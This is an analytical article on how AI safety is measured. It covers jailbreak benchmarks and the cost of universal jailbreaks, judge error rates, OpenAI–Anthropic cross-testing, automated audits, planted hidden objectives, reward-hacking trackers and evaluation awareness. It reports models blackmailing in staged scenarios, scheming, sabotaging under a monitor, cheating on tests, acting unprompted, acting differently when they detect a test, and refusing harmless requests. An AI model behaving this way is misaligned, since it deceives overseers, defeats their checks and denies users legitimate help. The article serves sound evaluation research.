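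Fixing the judge's temperature at 0 is an obvious improvement because it makes the verdicts consistent, though they can still be wrong. Requiring unanimity is harder to defend, because a judge that flags a harmful reply 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will flag it ten times in a row only 35 per cent of the time. A majority vote would remove much of the noise and discard fewer successful attacks.

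Many attacks also have settings of their own, and papers tend to report the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried nine configurations of one attack and 36 of another on 100 requests from HarmBench. These are their results for three cases, in per cent:

| Attack and model | Best configuration | Average configuration | Requests that any configuration unlocked |
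|---|---|---|---|
| First attack, Mistral 7B | 69 | 39.7 | 88 |
| Second attack, Mistral 7B | 81 | 15.9 | 100 |
| Second attack, Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 2.7 | 43 |

They want papers to report all three numbers. A defender can use the average to judge whether the headline figure is typical, but the average depends on which configurations the researchers chose, and adding a few useless ones would lower it. The last column is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. But it allows 9 or 36 attempts per request, so some of the increase probably comes from trying again. It would be more informative if papers also reported the result of repeating the best configuration the same number of times.

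### MLCommons' paired test

MLCommons runs AILuminate, a general safety benchmark with more than 24,000 test prompts in each supported language. In October 2025 it released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark, which its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* called "a new standard for measuring AI security." Version 1.0 followed in October 2026. Its authors include people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and universities.

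The benchmark tests each model with and without attacks, using the same underlying requests.

1. The testers choose 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm.
2. They send each seed to the model unaltered and record how often the reply is unsafe.
3. They apply published attacks to the seeds and send the results to the same model with the same settings.
4. The same automated judge scores both sets of replies.

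The Resilience Gap is the share of a model's replies that are safe without attacks minus the share that are safe under attack. It distinguishes a model that the attacks made less safe from one that gave unsafe answers even without them.

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They left out closed ones partly because the companies' terms may prohibit such tests and partly because they wanted to keep the prompts private. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The increase differed greatly between kinds of harm:

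| Kind of harm | Unsafe without attacks (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

The models were best at refusing plain requests about violence and weapons, and these categories also had the largest gaps. Each category's figure without attacks comes from only 192 replies (24 seeds across eight models), so the 1.56 per cent for violent crimes represents three replies.

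The overall success rate is an average over 11 attacks. The two most effective categories of attack had success rates of 35.7 and 32.8 per cent, while four others had rates between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent. As with image classifiers, averaging over attacks understates the danger.

The reported gap in version 0.5 was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the fall to 7.57 as progress, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result.

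### A judge that calls safe replies unsafe

MLCommons' judge is a group of language models that score each reply on two scales from 0 to 2. One covers whether the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other covers whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a reply that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

To calibrate the judge, Maple and colleagues collected human labels for 859 replies. Nine people labelled the first 40 and agreed closely on the final verdict (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). One person labelled the rest. Compared with these labels, the judge missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. The team tuned it to miss few unsafe replies, which tends to produce more false alarms.

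These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. With a TPR of 83.6 per cent and an FPR of 37.9 per cent, the observed rate would be at least 37.9 per cent even if every reply were safe, but the benchmark's observed rates were 11.08 and 18.65 per cent. The 859 replies came from only 15 seeds and probably contained a higher share of borderline cases than the full benchmark. Plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, may be much more common in the full benchmark.

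As a result, nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores. If the judge flagged 83.6 per cent of the unsafe attacked replies (its TPR) and 5 per cent of the safe ones (its FPR), the true unsafe rate under attack was about 17 per cent. With the same TPR and an FPR of 15 per cent, the true rate was about 5 per cent.

The Resilience Gap has the same weakness. If the judge's error rates were the same with and without attacks, the observed gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, and therefore smaller. But Maple and colleagues say replies to attacks are harder to judge. If the true unsafe rate were 7 per cent both with and without attacks, a rise in the FPR from about 6 to 14 per cent would be enough to produce the whole 7.57-point gap. This is an extreme case, and there is no evidence that it happened, but the calibration can't rule it out.

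MLCommons grades each model by comparing its rate of unsafe replies with that of a reference model. It expects this to offset part of the judge's error, but the comparison can offset only error that affects all models equally. The top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit of 0.1 per cent unsafe replies, so a model that gives no unsafe replies would usually miss that grade if the judge wrongly flagged more than one safe reply in a thousand.

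### Models that looked safer under attack

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without one.

An attack may be scored as a failure for several reasons. The model might recognise the attack from how the prompt looks and refuse, which would be a real defence. It might misunderstand the altered request and reply with something harmless, which would be luck and may happen less often as models improve. Or the judge might fail to recognise a harmful answer in an unusual format, which would be a measurement error. Maple and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

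The choice of seed prompts may have contributed. The team tested candidate prompts on 12 models and kept only those for which the judge labelled at least two replies unsafe. They wanted prompts that could produce harm, but a judge prone to false alarms would also have led them to keep some prompts whose replies were safe. Such prompts would raise the unsafe rate measured without attacks and make a negative gap more likely.

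Testing a harmless counterpart to each attack would help separate the explanations. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a benign one and reports how often a model refuses the benign ones. If Kimi K2.6 also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, its negative gap would look more like a reaction to style than a judgement about harm. Maple and colleagues say they may test this. For now, the negative gaps are a reason not to rank these three models above the others on resilience.

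### The price of a general bypass

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, instead asked how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI built a toolkit that combines known techniques automatically, then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI also reports that the $58 attack worked in every domain tested, which the definition of a universal jailbreak does not require, and that the cost for Grok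 in the cyber domain alone was $24.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand and that other developers already defend against. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, says that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security, but that a model that fails it is behind the state of the art. This is a modest and defensible use of a threshold because, as with image classifiers, one working attack is enough to prove a failure. FAR.AI hopes that governments will use the standard when they buy AI systems.

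FAR.AI's leaderboard and MLCommons' benchmark have no models in common, so neither can be used to check the other's results. They also cover different harms. The leaderboard is limited to weapons and cyberattacks, while the benchmark includes hate, privacy and self-harm.

### Whether cost is a better unit

When every model eventually fails, measuring the effort an attack takes is clearly more informative than measuring how often attacks succeed. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that every system tested could be broken, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. A success rate of 100 per cent both times would not have shown that improvement.

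The price of a successful attack also reflects how many attempts it takes. In a simple model, if each candidate attack costs $3 to test and one in 20 works, finding a working one costs $60 on average. Readers can compare that with a particular attacker's budget. An attack success rate accounts for the number of attempts only if testers state it. Gray Swan's tracker does this by reporting how often attackers compromise a model "within 15 attacks", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

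But the price of a jailbreak depends on the search as well as the model. FAR.AI says that its figures describe an attacker using its own toolkit, and that expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. A better toolkit would lower the price even if the model hadn't changed. If the price includes the developer's query fees, cutting those fees would lower it too, so a standard should also require evaluators to report the number of queries. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can use it for free.

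A search that finds no successful attack gives only a loose lower bound on the average cost of finding one. In the simple model, at 95 per cent confidence, spending $14,000 without success is consistent with an average cost as low as about $4,700. FAR.AI may calculate its bound differently, but any such figure needs a stated margin of error.

Measuring the price of breaking a model still requires a judge to decide whether an attack worked on three-quarters of the requests. False positives become less of a problem, because judge errors alone are unlikely to push a useless attack past the 75 per cent line, but missed successes matter more. Suppose an attack works on 80 per cent of requests and the judge has a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 2 per cent. The observed rate is 72.4 per cent, so the judge would reject a real universal jailbreak, and the model would look more expensive to break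 than it is.

Neither unit measures how much harm a jailbreak would allow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating for individual jailbreaks that tries to account for this harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much capability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how widely the jailbreak applies, and how easy it is to deploy and to discover. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments. As existing tools improve, the same capability score will also come to mean something different.

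Cost is a better measure than success rate for comparing well-defended models, provided that everyone uses the same toolkit and judge, but a standard can include both. Testers can plot the success rate of the best attack they have found so far against the amount spent on the search. FAR.AI's figure is the amount at which this curve passes 75 per cent, and an attack success rate is the curve's height at a fixed budget. If testers published the whole curve for each domain, with the judge's error rates for each model, a buyer worried about casual misuse and a government worried about a well-funded group could read the same curve at different budgets.

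## Alignment: giving several companies' models the same tests

A jailbreak test measures how a model responds to someone trying to misuse it. Alignment tests also examine what a model does when nobody asks for anything harmful, such as whether it flatters its users, cheats on a task or lies about what it has done. Companies have mostly written these tests for their own models and run them in private. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of theirs on each other's models, and on 27 August they published the results together.

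### The 2025 exercise

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and a parallel post (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in private before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

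Each company used the other's public API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model, and both relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore apply to the models, not to ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can have extra instructions and filters.

| Behaviour | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were especially willing to help; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
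| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 did this clearly in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | 9% of runs for o3 and 1% for o4-mini |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
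| Scheming in 13 staged tasks, 100 runs each | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, with almost no difference between the companies |

Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", but they had some concerns about misuse and sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) in every model except o3. In their summary, they rate o4-mini as equal to or better than Anthropic's own models, but in their account of the main audit they group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures.

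Neither company claimed its comparison was exact. One difficulty is that a company usually writes tests by looking for faults in its own models. OpenAI's testers had found conversations that got its models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to Claude. The Claude models did better than o3, but we would expect that even if all the models were equally good, because nobody had searched for conversations that would make Claude fail. OpenAI had likewise developed nearly all the scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults.

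The harness could favour the tester's own models instead. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only harness it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6 per cent of conversations. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to carry out a harmful side task during a harmless main task while a monitor watches. Claude models succeeded at the sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to how well the models could work in this harness, which discarded their private reasoning between turns.

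Some scores also need interpretation before anyone can say which model is better aligned. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has instructions to speak only in poems, and then a user describes what looks like a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. The test counts this as a failure to follow instructions, though OpenAI rightly considers it a success.

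The factual questions raise a similar problem. In an invented example, model A answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while model B answers all 100 and gets 50 right. Both are right half the time when they answer, but A makes 15 errors and B makes 50. Someone who wants few false statements will prefer A, and someone who wants useful answers may prefer B. OpenAI found much the same pattern, in which o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. A shared benchmark would need a rule for how many refusals count as much as one error.

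### The second agreement

It is unclear whether the two companies agreed to repeat the exercise. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of that report, lawyers were working earlier in the year on a legally binding contract. A person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had completed it before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment.

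Other accounts differ. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way, while *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had called off the deal after it reached the contracts stage. None of these accounts reports that any new testing took place.

Under the reported terms, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, as in 2025, and neither would have been allowed to keep the other's data. If that ban covered the test conversations, nobody could have checked the judge's verdicts later.

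Competition law is another obstacle. SBS reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that cooperation between leading companies could break antitrust rules. After he called for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development and rivals expressed agreement, paying subscribers filed an antitrust suit. Joint safety testing is different from coordinating the pace of development, but a company's lawyers might still prefer to leave the testing to an outside group.

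### How one model audits another

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated audit, in which one language model tested another. Petri, Anthropic's audit tool, follows the same basic steps.

1. A person writes a short scenario. Anthropic used 250 of them in the exercise.
2. The auditor, a language model, acts out the scenario. It writes the standing instructions for the model under test, plays the user, and makes up the contents of files and the results of tools.
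3. The target, which is the model under test, replies. The auditor chooses its next message in light of the reply, and they continue for many turns.
4. The judge, also a language model, reads the conversation and scores it for each behaviour of interest, such as sycophancy.
5. The software averages the scores for each target.

In the exercise, the auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the judge was the ordinary version. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. The judge could not see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where the target named itself.

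Long conversations can reveal behaviour that single questions would miss. When the auditor played a user with apparent delusions, the targets generally disagreed at first and suggested that the user seek help. Some became encouraging after the user ignored this for a few turns.

But an auditor that improvises may end up testing something other than what was intended. One scenario was meant to test whether a model would protect its current goals against a planned change. The auditor played a partner in a wealth management firm who wanted to earn higher fees from clients. GPT-4.1 complied, recommending leveraged funds and cryptocurrency for a cautious 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income. This behaviour is worrying, but it is evidence about misuse and has little bearing on whether the model protects its goals.

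The auditor can also steer the target's behavior. In a scenario about unfair water distribution during a drought, the auditor raised the possibility of alerting the public in its working notes, then supplied a file of press contacts. GPT-4.1, the target, emailed the reporters without being told to, but the file made this more likely, and another target might never have received such a hint.

Bowman and colleagues say the absolute scores mean little because they depend heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of scenarios. They put more trust in clear differences between models, but even those can depend on the auditor. In the first audit, o3 often matched or beat the Claude models. The team ran a second audit with Claude Sonnet 4, which received no scenarios and looked for bad behaviour on its own, 50 times for each target. In that audit, o3 had no advantage over the Claude models.

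The team published no scores for strategic deception or self-preservation, which are among the behaviours that worry safety researchers most. Automated audits were weakest on these behaviours because the auditor often failed to set up the complicated scenarios properly, and the judge often failed to track the consequences of the target's actions.

### Models with a planted secret

When an audit finds no faults in a model, either the model has none or the audit missed them. To tell which, researchers need to test the audit on models whose faults they already know.

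Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked other teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. AuditBench turns this idea into a benchmark, a collection of models with known hidden behaviours on which people can compare audit methods. Each model's planted behaviour is the ground truth, and a method's detection rate is the share of models in which it finds that behaviour.

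A detection rate is of little use without a false alarm rate, and measuring false alarms requires testing models without hidden behaviours as well. Suppose a method flags 80 per cent of the models that have a hidden behaviour and 25 per cent of those that don't. If one real model in 20 has a hidden behaviour, then among 1,000 models the method would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag about 238, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

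It is harder to know whether planted behaviours resemble ones that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a single behaviour that they can describe in a sentence, so that they can score the answers. A natural fault might be vaguer, appear only in unusual situations, or come mixed with several others. It could also be easier to find, if researchers had trained their models to hide the planted behaviour and no training had hidden the natural one. A high detection rate on planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a method would find natural ones. A low rate is more informative, as with the artificial networks in InterpBench, because a method should find simple planted behaviours unless something specific prevents it.

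Cheating on programming tasks is another source of known answers, and models do it without being specially trained to. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the test files. The team looked for cheating with hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files, and compared all three with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

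### Gray Swan's tracker

Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 benchmarks, tests for it as its main measure of alignment. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, launched the tracker on 1 December 2026. The company writes the tests, runs them on new models and keeps the test items private.

The reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The tracker has scores for 20 models, including these:

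| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | iAfrica |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | iAfrica |

The published accounts don't quite agree. iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, led by GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's press release (2026) also gives the two companies' models the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent, but GPT-6.2 Astra is not among the five models it names. Gray Swan's own site lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 per cent, which is lower, and therefore better, than 9.5. The press release may describe an earlier set of results, which is a good reason for a tracker to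 date and number its versions.

The large differences are still convincing, because chance or a few badly designed scenarios could not explain why one model cheats in under 1 per cent of runs and another in over 60 per cent. The small differences are less reliable. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 per cent, so the gap of 3.3 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario.

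The two Gemini results also make it hard to draw conclusions about companies. Google's models are near both ends of the table, so a buyer should look up the particular model.

The score's meaning is less clear than its name suggests. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and filed no report. That is bad behaviour, but it could be carelessness, whereas editing a scorer is hard to do by accident. Developers would learn more about what to fix from separate scores for the different kinds of cheating.

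Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI companies, so it has a financial interest in good relations with some of the developers it ranks. It says it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes models. The results show no obvious favouritism, since iAfrica lists Nvidia's open-weight models among the worst for reward hacking. However, outsiders cannot check the scenarios because the items are private. It would help to have an independent reviewer who could see them under a confidentiality agreement.

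Access to a model's private reasoning would make cheating easier to identify. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale. Outside testers often can't see that reasoning, and in 2025 Anthropic had to leave out some of its own tests because they relied on it.

### Models that recognise a test

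Evaluation awareness can make the observed rate of bad behaviour a mixture of two different rates:

observed rate = a × t + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, t is its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and u is its rate in the others. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1 per cent of runs when they recognise the test and in 10 per cent when they don't. If the first recognises 20 per cent of the tests, its observed rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 per cent. If the second recognises 80 per cent, its observed rate is 2.8 per cent. The second model's observed rate is about a third of the first's, although the two would misbehave equally often in real use.

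OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers measured how often models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to their task. After the researchers trained models to read and reason about rules against scheming, the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which makes the result harder to interpret.

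By the formula's rough estimate, if the training had changed only o3's awareness of being tested, o3 would have had to recognise at least 97 per cent of the tests afterwards, and behave perfectly in all of those, to bring the rate down to 0.4 per cent. Awareness therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, but it could easily account for part of it, and the improvement in real use might be much smaller than thirtyfold.

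Newer models appear to make the problem worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI also found that the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but similar scores do not suggest similar behaviour if awareness has risen. For example, a model might misbehave in 4 per cent of all test runs, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, it misbehaves in 8 per cent of the remaining runs. If it recognises four-fifths, it misbehaves in 20 per cent of them.

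Testers can count how often a target model mentions being tested and report those runs separately. This would miss any awareness the model doesn't put into words, and thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra was already often aware of being tested without saying so. A shared benchmark should still report the count for every model, because models with very different counts can't be fairly ranked on their scores alone. More realistic scenarios would also help, though a public scenario becomes easier to recognise once it enters training data.

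### From a model to a product

Even a model that never suspects a test may behave differently inside a product than it did in the test. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as B = f(M, S, C), where B is the deployed system's behaviour, M is the model, S is the scaffolding (instructions, memory, tools and interface) and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system.

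They give the example of two medical systems built on the same model. One passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model and returns the answer. The other has the model collect the patient's history, medicines and allergies before answering. Testing the model alone can't show which system is safer, because both use the same model.

The team also audited 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Two trained coders rated each benchmark on eight properties that matter when people use a system. None measured whether a reply helps the user check it, for instance by citing evidence or admitting uncertainty. Only one assessed whether users can steer how the model works, and it did so only partly.

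The audit is less damning than it sounds. Some of the 16 benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so it's not surprising that they don't measure these properties. The sample also leaves out staged tests of agents, such as Anthropic's and Gray Swan's. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the properties come from research on how people use computers, and a list drawn up by people worried about deception would have produced different gaps.

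Their experiment is more persuasive. They tested three models in four set-ups, with 180 conversations in total. Coders who did not know the set-up scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user to check it. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.42 to 2.00 when its instructions asked for this kind of help. GPT-4o, which was two years old by then, stayed at 0.33 in every set-up. The two models would have looked nearly equal when tested without those instructions, even though products that included them would have performed very differently. With about 15 conversations for each combination of model and set-up, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

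OpenAI met the same difficulty in 2025. In one test, it told a model to act as a mathematics tutor and never give away the answer, then tried to talk the model into revealing it. OpenAI's models accept a developer message as well as a system message. Including a developer message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison because Claude has no equivalent, which made the comparison more even but less like how developers use OpenAI's models.

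Critics of Vishwarupe and colleagues could reply that only tests of models allow comparisons between companies, since every product is different. The team proposes using the same scaffolding for every model. This would make results comparable, but the choice of scaffolding could favour some models, as Anthropic's text-only harness did. A better protocol would test each model twice, once in a common set-up and once in the set-up its developer recommends, and publish both scores.

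In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic warned that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but could fail a person who needs sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and using a language model to play the user over several turns. In one example, the user asks about helping a widowed relative find a partner, then slowly turns the request into a romance scam.

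Under the paper's scoring rule, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a conversation. This makes sense for serious harm, but it makes the score depend on the conversation's length. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of failing at each reply, independently of the others, it will fail 28 per cent of conversations with 16 replies and 55 per cent of those with 40. Two laboratories that both follow Anthropic's advice could therefore report very different figures for the same model unless they also agree on conversation length.

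Multi-turn tests are more realistic, but they are still simulations, so they can't show how often real users would create the conditions in which a model fails. Bowman and colleagues said explicitly that they were looking for the worst things a model might try to do, not estimating how likely those things were in practice.

### What an imperfect common test can find

A shared test that is too crude to rank similar models can still expose a serious fault. After the 2025 exercise, Jiahao Sun, chief executive of FLock.io, told News Ghana that the companies' internal testing had missed the problems the exercise found. He argued for shared safety benchmarks and regular outside audits.

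The companies' own reports support a weaker version of this claim. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings on misuse and other faults generally matched areas it was already working on, and that it had seen similar strengths in its reasoning models internally. But it said Anthropic had also covered some unusual areas outside OpenAI's main focus in testing, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour in long conversations. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results.

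A comparison with a rival can also show that a fault is avoidable, which a company can't easily learn from testing its own models. Before the exercise, OpenAI could have believed that a model answering without web access had to make many factual errors, and Anthropic could have believed that a model had to refuse often to avoid them. The other company's results give each a reason to look for a better compromise. Likewise, the developer of a model that cheats in 62.8 per cent of Gray Swan's runs can hardly argue that all capable agents do so.

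Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require testers to work with unfamiliar models. They think publishing the test materials is often a more practical way to let other developers and outside groups run the tests. OpenAI found its tests fairly easy to run on Claude, but said more standardised software would make the next exercise easier.

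## What another group needs to repeat a test

Standardised software helps, but a group repeating a test also needs to know what choices the first group made, and developers can leave out even basic ones. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two Stanford researchers looked in its system card (the developer's account of how it tested the model) for details of an internal test of how often the model makes things up. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the card didn't include the number of test items.

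### Choices that belong in the protocol

Another group needs more than a model's name to repeat a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the same model can have different abilities depending on which provider runs it. A provider might compress the model's weights or limit how much text it can process at once, and software faults can also make the model perform worse. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record the provider and model version, and to compare some early results with published scores.

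Comparing scores with the developer's can catch a badly configured model, but it can also create false agreement. A group that looks for mistakes only when the scores differ will miss mistakes that make the scores match.

Evaluators also have to record the prompts, the temperature, how much reasoning they let the model do, and whether its safeguards were on. They have to document the judge in the same way, along with the code that passes text to it. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes faults the researchers found in their own software while testing two small models on five safety benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the program that read one model's answers could parse only 44 per cent of them and counted the rest as wrong. In another case, the team changed the format of the questions to see whether scores would move, but the scoring code built its own prompts and ignored the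 change, so the model would have looked perfectly stable because it was answering the same questions twice.

Neither fault shows up in a final score. This was one team's code, so we can't tell how common such faults are, but another group would have little chance of finding them without the logs. The Network recommends keeping all inputs and outputs of the model and the judge, along with the exact version of the code.

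The budget matters too, because many models do better with more attempts or more reasoning. So does the number of runs. If a test has n items and a model attempts each one k times, the standard error of its average score is roughly

√(B/n + W/(nk))

where B measures how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and W measures the randomness of a single attempt.

Suppose a model scores 50 per cent on 100 items. If it always solves half of them and never solves the others, B (the variance between items) is 0.25 and W (the variance between runs on the same item) is 0. Another group using the same items would get 50 per cent, but a new set of 100 items would give a score with a standard error of 5 points. If the model instead has an even chance on every item, B is 0 and W is 0.25. A single run has a standard error of 5 points even on the same items, and averaging ten runs reduces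 it to 1.6 points.

To judge how closely its result should agree with the original, another group needs separate figures for the variation between runs and the variation between test items, not a single margin of error. NIST's report AI 800-3 describes statistical methods for separating the two and applies them to 22 models and three benchmarks.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The benchmark tests ability, not safety, but it is an unusually clear example of how a harness can affect a score.

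In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had done badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two reasons. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

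ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations, as OpenAI had done. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

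| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Nobody could convert one column into the other by adding a constant. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Astra even did worse with low effort than with none in the Standard harness. (The table has no margins of error, and its twelve results cost about $360,000 in total, so few outside groups could afford to check them.)

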